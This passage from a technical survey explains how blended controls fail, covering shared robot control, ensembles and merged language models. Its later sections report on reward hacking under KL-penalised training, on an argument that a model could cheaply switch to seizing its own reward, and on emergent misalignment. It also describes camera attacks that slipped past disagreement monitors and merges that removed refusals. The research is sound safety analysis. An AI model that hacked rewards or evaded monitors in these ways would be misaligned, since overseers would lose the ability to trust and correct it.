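3. It moves the goal in that direction, up to a set distance, to the spot with the least risk of collision.
4. A motion planner works out how to reach the new goal and drives the wheelchair.

Jiang and colleagues had twenty students drive a wheelchair through a doorway, first with clear space around the doorway and then with two people standing nearby. They asked the students to follow a path marked on the floor that wasn't programmed into the wheelchair, and judged responsiveness by how far the wheelchair strayed from it. They found that the wheelchair was significantly more responsive with goal blending than with a system that averaged motor commands, and users were more satisfied with goal blending. One student needed many attempts to get through the crowded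 doorway with averaged commands but succeeded on the first try with goal blending.

The planner helps because it produces one complete movement, which is not blended with anyone else's. Averaging two goals is not enough on its own, because the average may lie inside an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by moving the goal to free space, but safety still depends on the planner and its map of obstacles.

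*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to driving, but describes the plans in words. The system reduces the car's planned path to a label such as "turn left", "slow down" or "stop", and describes the driver's steering and pedal use similarly. A model that interprets images and text then infers the driver's intention and either chooses one of the two plans or proposes a new one that combines parts of both. Nguyen and colleagues argue that averaging two paths destroys the intention behind each one. For example, averaging a path that overtakes an open car door with one that stops behind it produces a path that does neither.

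In 180 driving-simulator scenarios, the system had a collision rate of 38.89%, compared with 46.11% for the same autonomous driver working alone. This doesn't show whether merging at the level of goals caused the improvement, because the system also received human input and the experiment didn't include a system that averaged the two paths.

A separate test of 40 scenarios used a simulated person who was often wrong. Even when only a quarter of that person's plans were correct, the system made the right choice 90% of the time and never rejected a correct human plan. But the system did not verify the plans it produced, so nothing would have caught an unsafe merged plan.

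### Filtering after the blend

All of these methods can still produce an unsafe command, so a designer may want to add a safety filter. The filter has to check the blended command, because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe.

Guler and colleagues put such a filter into the part of a robot arm's software that converts a desired hand position into joint angles. The system first averages the person's target position with the robot's, then searches for joint angles that bring the hand close to this average while satisfying a barrier condition for nearby obstacles.

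Simulations compared the filter with a softer method that penalised closeness to obstacles but could allow a collision if the task was rated important enough. The filter reduced the time spent in contact with obstacles and the depth of the contacts, but did not eliminate them. On a difficult shelf task, whose prescribed path deliberately clipped the frame, the arm averaged 16.8 collisions per run with the filter, 19.3 with the penalty and 44.1 with no protection. With moving obstacles, the averages were 2.1, 1.6 and 13.4 respectively. The remaining contacts occurred partly because the filter updated the arm's position in discrete steps and used approximate calculations.

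Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket without hitting the clutter around them. Without the filter, there were more collisions when the software blended the person's commands with the robot's guidance than when the person steered alone. The filter reduced collisions under blending, but the fewest occurred when the person steered alone with the filter on. The sample was too small for firm conclusions about collisions, but the pattern suggests that blending itself added risk in this cluttered scene and that the filter removed only part of it. It doesn't establish the strong claim, because the researchers did not test the robot's guidance without a person in this task.

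A filter also can't choose which side of an obstacle to pass on, so it may leave the robot stuck in front of the obstacle, which is the freezing Trautman described. Joint choice or goal blending can pick a side first, and the filter can then check the resulting command.

### What decides between the methods

Averaging the person's and the policy's commands is reasonable if they can differ only in how they carry out the same plan. This is usually true when both are reaching for the same side of the same cup and the space between their paths is clear. If they may choose different options, and an action between those options would cause harm, no rule for weighting their commands is enough by itself to make averaging safe. The system should instead choose one complete option, through joint choice, conditioning or a shared goal, or give either the person or the policy full control.

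Whether to use joint choice, conditioning or takeover depends on who is likely to be wrong. Joint choice and conditioning work well when the policy knows several good ways to do a task and the person's input is imprecise. They work less well when the person has seen something the policy missed, because the correct action may not be among the policy's options. Takeover gives the person the most authority in that case, but it also gives full authority to a startled driver. A system that relies on takeover therefore needs a filter that blocks unrecoverable commands without blocking every command the policy would not have chosen.

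How quickly an override must take effect depends on its purpose. A slow, smooth blend may be acceptable for collecting training data under supervision. If the override is meant to prevent an accident, the designer should measure how long the machine takes to follow the person's command and compare that time with how quickly the danger can develop.

A shared-control system should never average a person's command to stop with the policy's command. If the policy moves a robot arm at 40 centimetres per second and the person commands zero, an equal blend keeps the arm moving at 20. Under the rules that Zhou and colleagues tested, the arm would keep moving at 40, because a centred joystick counts as no input and returns full control to the policy. To hold the arm still, the person needs a separate stop control that bypasses the blend.

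## Averaging the actions of several models

Averaging can steer a robot between two safe options even when no person shares the controls. This can happen because a policy has learned to average the actions of the people who demonstrated a task, or because a running system averages several predictions from one policy or the outputs of several policies.

### Why squared error favours the middle

Many robot policies learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and a neural network learns to predict their actions from what the robot observes. The traditional method trains the network to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and the demonstrated actions.

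Suppose that people who see the same thing take various actions a, with mean μ. If the network predicts c, its expected squared error is

E(c − a)² = E(a − μ)² + (c − μ)².

The prediction affects only the last term, which is smallest when c = μ. With enough data and capacity, the network therefore predicts the mean action, even if nobody ever took it.

If half the demonstrators in the corridor pass the obstacle at +2 metres and half at −2, a network that predicts +2 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 8. A network that predicts 0 has a squared error of 4. Training to minimise squared error therefore leads to a prediction of 0, which hits the obstacle, rather than to either safe plan. If 70% of the demonstrators pass on the right, the prediction is +0.8, which still hits the obstacle. This is the blend from the first example, with the share of demonstrators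 in place of the weight w.

Minimizing the absolute error instead gives the median demonstration, which is +2 when 70% pass on the right. But if the demonstrators split evenly, every position from −2 to +2 has the same absolute error, so training doesn't steer the network away from the obstacle.

Generative policies, such as the one in Assistron, avoid this average by drawing a random sample, so the same observation can lead to a pass on the right in one run and on the left in another. For years, roboticists commonly gave this as the reason generative policies outperform those trained on squared error.

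### Averaging samples from one policy

If a generative policy does choose between distinct options, averaging many of its samples should ruin the resulting action. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by averaging 64 samples at a time on three simulated tasks. The score fell from 0.97 with a single sample to 0.95 with the average for pushing a T-shaped block, from 0.99 to 0.97 for a series of kitchen chores, and from 0.80 to 0.76 for Tool Hang, which involves a precise insertion.

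The team also drew samples in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as one where the robot could equally well go around a block to the left or the right. The samples formed a single cluster, and in the block example they all went to the same side.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Each observation contains so many numbers that two demonstrations rarely show conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The network can then learn to switch abruptly between options as the view changes. In the corridor, it might go right when the robot is a centimetre to the right of the centre line and left when it is a centimetre to the left.

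In October 2026, a different team from the one behind SAPS repeated the test with three large pretrained policies (Zhou, You and colleagues, *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*). Each time a policy planned, the team either used one sample or averaged 16 complete action chunks, including the gripper commands.

| Policy and simulated benchmark | Attempts per method | One sample | Average of 16 |
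|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 on RoboCasa-GR1 (24 tasks) | about 480 | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO (40 tasks) | 4,000 | 97.25% | 97.33% |
| Cosmos3-Nano on LIBERO-10 (10 tasks) | 100 | 96% | 98% |

Average success did not fall on any of the three, but results for individual tasks varied widely. On RoboCasa-GR1, averaging raised success at moving an object from a plate to a bowl by 30 points, from 8 of 20 attempts to 14 of 20. It lowered success at moving an object from a plate to a cardboard box by 26 points, from 9 of 20 to 4 of 21. Overall, 12 tasks improved and 12 got worse.

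These swings are probably mostly noise. With about 20 attempts per task, chance alone would typically change a task's result by about 14 points, and the typical change was 15. On LIBERO, where each task had 100 attempts, the changes ranged from −3 to +7 points. The experiments are good evidence that averaging did little harm overall, but the RoboCasa-GR1 results can't show whether it harmed a particular task.

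### Another reason squared error does poorly

If these policies rarely face distinct options, squared-error training must have some other weakness, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests. Pan and colleagues gave generative policies and policies trained with squared error the same network on 28 benchmarks. The generative policies led by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand precision. Pan and colleagues attribute the lead to refining each action in several steps, with noise added during training.

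Zhou and colleagues blame the distribution of errors. Under squared error, each example affects training in proportion to the size of its error. In robot data, very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, so a few examples dominate training and the network may learn the rest poorly.

Their remedy has the network also predict how large its error is likely to be, and gives less weight to errors that exceed this. If an error is k times the predicted size, its weight is

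(c + 1) / (c + k²), with c = 4 as the recommended setting.

An error four times the predicted size gets a weight of 5/20, or one quarter, so it affects training no more than an error of the predicted size. This method is called Student-t regression, after a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. GR00T fine-tuned on RoboCasa-GR1 succeeded 35.6% of the time with squared error, 42.3% with generative training and 50.0% with Student-t regression. The Student-t policy predicts one action per observation, so it can't represent distinct options. Its higher success rate than the generative policy is strong evidence that distinct options were not the main issue on this benchmark.

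This doesn't entirely rule out a role for distinct options, because giving less weight to large errors also moves the prediction towards the more common option. With 70% of demonstrators passing on the right, Student-t regression with c = 4 would put the robot at about +1.3, which clears the obstacle, while squared error would put it at +0.8. With an even split, both predict 0. One of Pan and colleagues' tests also leaves distinct options some role. When they retrained both kinds of policy on Tool Hang, using demonstrations from a policy that always did the same thing in the same situation, the generative policy's lead shrank from 20 points to 8.

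### Averaging overlapping predictions

Many robot policies, including Assistron's, predict a chunk of several actions instead of a single action. *NestDex* (2026) explains that a robot that carries out a whole chunk before planning again reacts late to new observations and may jerk where two chunks meet. If the robot plans at every step, the chunks overlap, so it has several predictions for the same moment. With temporal ensembling, a technique from *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), the robot carries out a weighted average of these predictions. In the version *BAKU* (2024) describes, prediction i, counting from the oldest, has weight e^(−m·i), and m controls how quickly new observations take effect.

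Averaging is dangerous if the policy changes its plan. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. Averaging the two softens the sudden change of direction but produces poor actions in between. On 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing, temporal ensembling performed poorly even without delay, and the team concluded that these tasks contain distinct options.

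On a real two-armed robot with a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds added to each prediction, temporal ensembling made the arms oscillate so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop. This is a serious practical failure, but delay alone can cause oscillation, so it isn't clear evidence about the effect of averaging distinct options.

Black and colleagues instead keep the actions that the robot will carry out while it computes the next chunk, and generate the rest of that chunk to fit them. The new chunk therefore tends to continue the old plan. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes another method, Bidirectional Decoding, which samples several chunks and selects one.

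In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared policies' predictions with demonstrations the policies had not seen, on four simulated tasks. The average of overlapping predictions had a lower squared error than the chunks themselves. Its error was close to that of a true ensemble, which averages five separately trained policies.

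Arithmetic guarantees part of this benefit, because the squared error of an average never exceeds the average of the squared errors. In the corridor, a model that always passes on the right and one that always passes on the left each have an error of 8, while their average has an error of 4 and crashes. A lower prediction error therefore doesn't show that an average is safe. The average also predicted better than any single overlapping prediction, which is more informative because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

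Better prediction did not always lead to better performance. On Tool Hang, the robot succeeded in 75.2% of attempts when it carried out chunks of ten actions, but in only 42.2% with temporal ensembling. When it picked one of the same overlapping predictions at random at each step, it succeeded in 71.8%. Temporal ensembling was at most five percentage points worse than carrying out chunks on the other three tasks, and it was better on a separate set of 90 tasks (92.7% compared with 89.2%).

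The Tool Hang result still supports only the weak claim. Using the newest prediction alone succeeded in 28.0% of attempts and using the one from two steps earlier succeeded in 51.6%, so the average's success rate fell between those of two predictions it combined. The cause is unclear. It may be that demonstrators pause for varying lengths of time just before the insertion, as Pan and colleagues observed, because averaging "wait" and "move" produces a slow movement that no demonstrator made.

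Lazzati and colleagues also combined five policies that had learned from the same demonstrations but started from different random settings. With chunks of ten actions, the success rates were:

| Task | One policy | Average of five | One of five at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a bin | 97.2% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 85.4% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
| Transport (two arms) | 12.6% | 41.5% | 22.8% |
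| Tool Hang | 75.2% | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Averaging more than tripled success on Transport, while random selection was clearly better on Tool Hang. Averaging never did noticeably worse than a single policy. A designer who cares only about average success has good reason to try both methods.

### Why benchmarks can't settle the rare cases

Suppose one run in a thousand contains a situation like the corridor, where averaging causes a crash and a single sample doesn't. In the 4,000 LIBERO attempts, averaging would then cause about four crashes and lower the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Two sets of 4,000 attempts would differ by about 0.4 points by chance alone, so the problem would almost certainly not show up in the benchmark results. The benchmark also records only whether the robot completed the task, so a crash counts the same as a harmless timeout.

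The benchmarks also have the sparse data that Pan and colleagues describe. More demonstrations from more people would probably contain more conflicts between similar situations. Zhou and colleagues recommend their method only for tasks with few distinct options.

Averaging two separate controllers can be unsafe even when averaging each one's own samples is safe. If all 64 samples from a learned policy go around the block to the left, so does their average. But the policy and an override come from different designers or different data, and the override may go right every time. Each would look perfectly consistent in a sampling test, and their average would still hit the block. The experiments with samples provide almost no evidence about this case. The five-policy experiment is closer, but its policies all learned from the same demonstrations.

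### When one prediction is badly wrong

A large enough error in one prediction can also move the mean any distance, even when there are no distinct options to blend. Suppose eight predictions overlap in the corridor. Seven put the robot at +2, but a faulty camera image causes the eighth to put it at −14. The mean is 0, in the centre of the obstacle. The median, the middle value when the predictions are in order, is still +2.

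Jiang's *Median Temporal Ensembling* (September 2026) proposes replacing the weighted mean in temporal ensembling with the median of each part of the action, such as each direction of movement. The weights matter little here because, with m at its usual value of 0.01, the weights of eight predictions differ by at most 7%.

If fewer than half of the predictions are corrupt, the median stays between the lowest and highest sound predictions. The median could exceed every sound prediction only if at least half of the predictions did, and all of those would be corrupt.

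Jiang tested this in simulation by making small, deliberately harmful changes to some of the camera images. Across 53,704 moments when fewer than half of the predictions were corrupt, the median always stayed within the range of the uncorrupted ones, while the mean fell outside it 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the test. When the attack hit three of every seven images, a robot moving a can into a bin succeeded in 33.5% of 200 attempts with the mean and 67.5% with the median. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and level of corruption, the median was never worse than the mean, and it was significantly better in 15 of them.

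The median can outperform the mean even without an attacker. When two of every seven camera images arrived blank, success at the can task fell from 100% to 51% with the mean and to 69% with the median. Without corruption, Jiang found no significant difference between the two. All of these results come from simulation, and the blank-image result comes from a single task.

### A median that nobody proposed

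The guarantee covers each part of the action separately, which is not enough when the parts belong together. Suppose a drone is flying towards a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. Three models each propose where to pass it, in metres to the right of its centre and metres above:

(2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2).

The first proposal goes right, the second left and the third over the top, and each clears the obstacle by a metre. The sideways values are 2, −2 and 0, and the heights are 0, 0 and 2, so both medians are 0. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (0, 0), the centre of the obstacle, which none of the three proposed. No prediction was corrupt, and the result lies within the range of the proposals in both coordinates, as guaranteed. The mean, at (0, 0.67), also hits the obstacle.

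In Jiang's tests, the median almost always differed from every prediction, matching one in only 0.03% of 82,432 moments on the can task. It was still usually close to one, at a distance of about 13% of the average distance between predictions. This closeness is reassuring if the predictions describe roughly the same movement, but the drone's three proposals describe different movements.

A median can also fail when the action is a single number. If four of eight predictions are +2 and four are −2, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, which is 0. An odd number of predictions avoids this, because the median is then always one of them.

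### Comparing the rules

Voting is a natural alternative to averaging, but the models have to vote on whole plans. Suppose one model proposes that a drone swerve, another that it brake and a third that it climb, and any one of these is enough to avoid a crash. If they vote on each manoeuvre separately, each loses by two votes to one, and the drone hits the obstacle. A vote on whole plans ends in a three-way tie, which the designer can break by picking any of the three. With continuous actions, the system must first group similar proposals, since two models rarely propose exactly the same movement.

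Selecting one member's proposal also keeps a plan intact. The system can choose at random or pick the medoid, which is the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others. For the drone, the medoid is (0, 2), the safe route over the top. The last option is to stop or hand over to a backup controller when the members disagree.

Here is how these rules handle eight members in the corridor:

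| Rule | Four propose +2 and four −2 | Seven propose +2 and one −14 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0, a crash | 0, a crash |
| Median | 0, a crash | +2 |
| Vote on whole plans | A tie between two safe plans | +2 |
| Select the medoid | +2 or −2 | +2 |
| Select at random | +2 or −2 | −14 in one run out of eight |
| Stop on disagreement | Stops, though every plan is safe | Stops |

If every member's plan is safe, selecting one and keeping to it is safe by definition, however the system chooses. None of the averaging rules guarantees this. Keeping to the plan matters because a system that selects again at every step can alternate between plans. Jiang compared several rules on the can task with two of every seven images under attack. Over 50 attempts, the mean succeeded in 60%, the median in 88% and a medoid in 94%. Larger tests found no significant difference between the median and the medoids, so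 the stronger reason to use a medoid is that it keeps proposals whole.

Selection gives up the main benefit of averaging, which is that independent errors partly cancel. If five policies aim for the same point and each misses by about 10 centimetres in a random direction, their average misses by about 4.5 centimetres. A system can keep most of this benefit by grouping the proposals into distinct options, choosing one group, and averaging only within it. The average is safe if each group's proposals all lie in one convex set of safe actions.

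No rule in the table helps if all the members make the same mistake. If a misaligned camera shifts every proposal from +2 to 0, the members all agree on an action that causes a crash. Jiang demonstrated this with a pattern placed in the simulated scene, where it affected every image in nearly the same way. The mean and the median both succeeded in only 19% of attempts. With a stronger version of the pattern, success fell to 4%, but one monitor that measured disagreement between predictions never raised an alarm, and another did so in 2% of runs. When the attack altered each image separately, the errors differed and both monitors raised the alarm in 98% of runs. Agreement is better evidence of safety if the members use different sensors and learned from different data.

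Stopping when the models disagree also requires a safe way to stop. If they first disagree when the braking car is only 30 metres from the barrier, it is too late to stop, and the system has to choose a side and swerve.

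## Mixing language models with a safer reference

Developers can combine two language models by averaging quantities that produce their answers. They can't average the answers themselves, the way a robot averages two steering commands, because there is usually no word halfway between two words. There are three common ways to pull a capable model towards a more trusted one, which researchers call the reference. A developer can average the probabilities the two models give to each next word, penalize the capable model during training for departing from the reference, or average the numbers inside the two networks.

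### Averaging next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the conventional way to combine models, which is to average their probabilities, draw a token from the average, add it to the text and repeat. This is a step-by-step mixture, like Cubuktepe and colleagues' blend of command probabilities and the mixture that sent the robot into the pit.

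Suppose a patient needs 200 mg of a drug. Model A writes "2 tablets of 100 mg" and model B writes "1 tablet of 200 mg", and both are correct. Suppose also that each model keeps to its own tablet strength whatever number comes before it, perhaps because they learned from different product catalogues. Equal mixing then produces four answers, each a quarter of the time:

| Number from | Strength from | Answer | Total dose |
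|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 tablets of 100 mg | 200 mg |
| A | B | 2 tablets of 200 mg | 400 mg |
| B | A | 1 tablet of 100 mg | 100 mg |
| B | B | 1 tablet of 200 mg | 200 mg |

Neither model ever makes a mistake alone, but half of the mixture's answers are wrong, and a quarter of all its answers are double doses. With 90% of the weight on model A, 9% of answers are still double doses and another 9% are half doses.

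The error depends on how each model continues text it would not have written. If model B continued "2 tablets of" with "100 mg", every answer would be correct. Capable models often adapt this way, which is one reason token-level mixing can work well.

A developer can remove the error by reweighting the models at every token with the formula that fixed the pit example, without relying on them to adapt. The formula now uses the probability that each model would have written the text so far, instead of the probability of reaching a state. Only model A starts with "2", so after that token it has all the weight and completes its own answer. The mixture is again equivalent to tossing a coin once at the start to choose which model writes the whole answer.

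The correction also works when the models are less predictable. Suppose each model writes the other's number 10% of the time but always writes its own strength. On its own, model B now writes a double dose in 10% of answers, and model A never does. The reweighted mixture writes one in 5% of answers, while the ordinary mixture still does so in 25%.

### Scoring whole answers

Developers can also multiply the models' probabilities, which favours text that every model finds likely. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that multiplying token by token gives different results from multiplying over whole answers. They gave a small model, GPT-2, two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying at each token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little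 to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt.

The team then compared 200 completions with the model's response to a prompt that directly asked for a physicist and author. Scores for whole completions correlated with that response at 0.96, while token-by-token scores correlated at only 0.09.

Scoring every possible answer is impractical, so Chan and colleagues generate many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly copy those that best fit the whole-answer target. Their combined models were consistently more accurate than the best single model, and multiplying probabilities worked better than averaging them. In the dosage example, however, multiplying would leave no possible answer, because each model gives the other's answer a probability of zero.

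Token-level mixing is also harder for long answers, because models may split words into different tokens. If a mixture writes "So" as the start of "Sofia", a model that splits the name elsewhere has to continue from an unfamiliar fragment. *When to Ensemble* (2025) reports that the resulting errors accumulate, and that a method that averaged at every token did substantially worse when the models reasoned step by step. It proposes averaging only at selected tokens.

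Even a correctly reweighted mixture is no safer than the average of its members, so one bad model can do a lot of harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for a group of k models of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones:

1. Pick a model at random and have it write a complete answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would write that answer.
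3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer fails, try again. After R failures, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an answer the same probability, the system always accepts it. If one model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.001, the system accepts it only about 1% of the time.

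Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is 1 in 10,000 and R is 10, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The drawback is that the system often gives no answer when safe models word things differently. In the dosage example, with s set to 1, it would never answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, which is a serious obstacle for long texts. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify the unsafe models and exclude them from the group's decision.

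### Penalizing divergence during training

A developer can also use the reference during training, so that only one model has to run afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained only to raise the score may exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference, usually an earlier version of the same model. Training then maximizes

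E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The best possible model under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows why this formula gives the optimum. Apart from a constant, the objective equals −β times the divergence between π and the formula. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals the formula.

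The formula multiplies the reference's probability for a whole answer by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reference never writes "2 tablets of 200 mg", the trained model won't either, however high the reward. But if the reference writes a harmful answer one time in a million, a large enough reward can make it common. Suppose the harmful answer's reward is 14β higher than every other answer's. Its probability relative to the others then rises by a factor of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, so the trained model gives the harmful answer 55% of the time. Doubling β while keeping the rewards the same reduces this to about 0.1%.

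The penalty does not correct errors in the reward when the reference gives two answers the same probability. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators trained with the same formula, points out that the reward alone then determines their relative probability after training. If a wrong answer scores 2β higher than a correct one that is equally likely under the reference, the trained model will produce the wrong answer about seven times as often.

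### When the reference is only a model of someone trustworthy

A reference that never does harm would be a strong safeguard, but in practice the reference is a network trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable model can stay close to such a network without staying close to the people the network imitates.

Suppose a trusted operator would never press a certain button, but an imitation of the operator, trained on limited data, gives pressing it a 1% chance. A trained model that matches the imitation, including that 1% chance, has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes does something the operator never would. Training ensures that the imitation gives some probability to everything the operator does, but it can also leave some probability on actions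 the operator avoids.

Cohen and colleagues then show that this gap could persist even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator is a reweighted mixture like the one that fixed the dosage example, except that its members are all the computer programs that might describe the operator's behaviour. Shorter programs start with more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that describes the operator well. It has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward.
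2. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no past data can favour one over the other.
3. The twin is only slightly longer, since it mainly needs a description of the event and of the reward. If this takes 20 extra bits, the twin has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
4. Once the event happens, the trained model can act like the twin. This costs it a divergence of about 20 bits in total, however long it continues.

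More data about the operator barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as an AI system seizing control of its own reward, which they assume is possible.

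Their experiment tested a milder version, in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The reference was Mixtral, a model trained to predict text, which also wrote the student's lines. The team capped the total divergence for each conversation at 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A cap of 10 nats lets the model always do something that the reference does in one conversation out of 22,000.

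With a divergence cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no further divergence. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher learned to do this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the reference's conversations better than the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. In longer conversations with the same total cap, the teacher was silent about as often at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A small divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves like its reference.

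The experiment supports the claim that a model can incur a single penalty for switching to a simple, undesirable pattern, but it doesn't show that real systems would switch to anything catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and that the experiment did not test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple in general.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description of the operator assigns, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If models A and B were both plausible descriptions of a trusted pharmacist, this reference would give "1" and "2" a probability of zero and ask for help. With high probability, a system that stays close to this reference will stay at least as close to the operator. However, no one knows how to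 compute the reference efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small group of models as a substitute where errors could be catastrophic.

### Later work on the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more practical reason for the penalty. Developers train the reward model on answers from the initial language model, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Staying close to the initial model keeps the scores reliable, but limits how much the model can learn. As an alternative, the paper proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, because the scores tend to be more accurate there.

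*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested the penalty against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The penalty suppressed the problem, which is good evidence that it can help when the reference is already well behaved. But it also stopped models from learning some harmless tasks unlike those they had already learned. Earlier work found that the misbehaviour spreads after very little training without the penalty, so the protection is also fragile.

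*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a model can follow a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw. It also notes that developers have successfully trained large reasoning models without the penalty. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues had described the penalty as universal among leading models, but a designer should now check whether a particular model was trained with it.

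### Why averaging weights can fail, and why it often works

The third method averages the networks themselves. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are separate from the blending weight w. If two models have the same structure, a developer can average each pair of corresponding numbers:

θ = w·θ_A + (1−w)·θ_B.

This is the simplest form of model merging. It needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

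Averaging the weights of two models can produce a model that behaves very differently from both, because networks multiply their weights together. Suppose a tiny model refuses a harmful request whenever the product of two weights, u·v, is greater than 1. Model A has u = v = 2 and model B has u = v = −2, so the product is 4 in both and both refuse. Averaging them equally gives u = v = 0, and the merged model does not refuse. If model A's share of the average is w, the product is (4w − 2)², and the merged model fails to refuse for every w between 0.25 and 0.75. The same range of shares caused a crash in the corridor, though here the two original models behave identically.

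Merging usually works much better than this because developers normally merge models that started as copies of one network and changed only a little in later training. For small changes, a network's output is roughly linear in its weights, so the merged model's output is close to the average of the originals' outputs. If model B instead has u = 2.2 and v = 1.9, its product is 4.18, and averaging the two models' weights equally gives a product of 4.095, almost exactly halfway between 4 and 4.18.

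That approximation explains why related models rarely break when merged, but it does not make merging safe. Merging approximately averages the scores from which each model calculates its next-token probabilities, so a merged model could still combine the number of tablets from one correct prescription with the tablet strength from another.

### Merges that include a less safe model

Many studies merge a safe model with a less safe one. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged versions of the same model from before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The merged models were often more accurate than both originals. On a set of hard science questions, one merge of Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% before that training and 29.1% after it. It was also much less overconfident than the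 fully trained model. Toxicity rose as the merge gave more weight to the earlier model, but no merge was less safe than that model.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured 120 merges in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They started from three models and added either mathematical skill or the changes that stopped an "uncensored" version from refusing requests, using four merging methods at five strengths. For the simplest method, the table gives the share of 400 plainly worded harmful requests that the models answered.

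| Starting model | Addition | Not added | 60% added | Fully added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 19.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 19.5% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.0% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 17.0% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 48.3% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Uncensored | 48.3% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

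Merging with an uncensored model made all three starting models less safe, which supports the weak claim. The results do not support the strong claim. Across all 120 merges, no intermediate strength was more than 1.5 percentage points worse than the worse end of its range. That is a difference of six requests, which chance could easily produce.

Merging can also restore safety that a model lost while learning a new skill. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) found that adding the changes from safety training to specialist models made them safer and kept them useful. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safe model. On one version of Llama trained for mathematics, the merged model produced fewer harmful answers than the original safe model and solved 78.5% of the problems, more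 than the specialist model did before merging.

### Merges of two safe models

No published measurement appears to show two ordinary safe models becoming unsafe just from being merged. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), ordinary merges stayed about as safe as the original models, and the unsafe merges came from models the researchers had deliberately altered.

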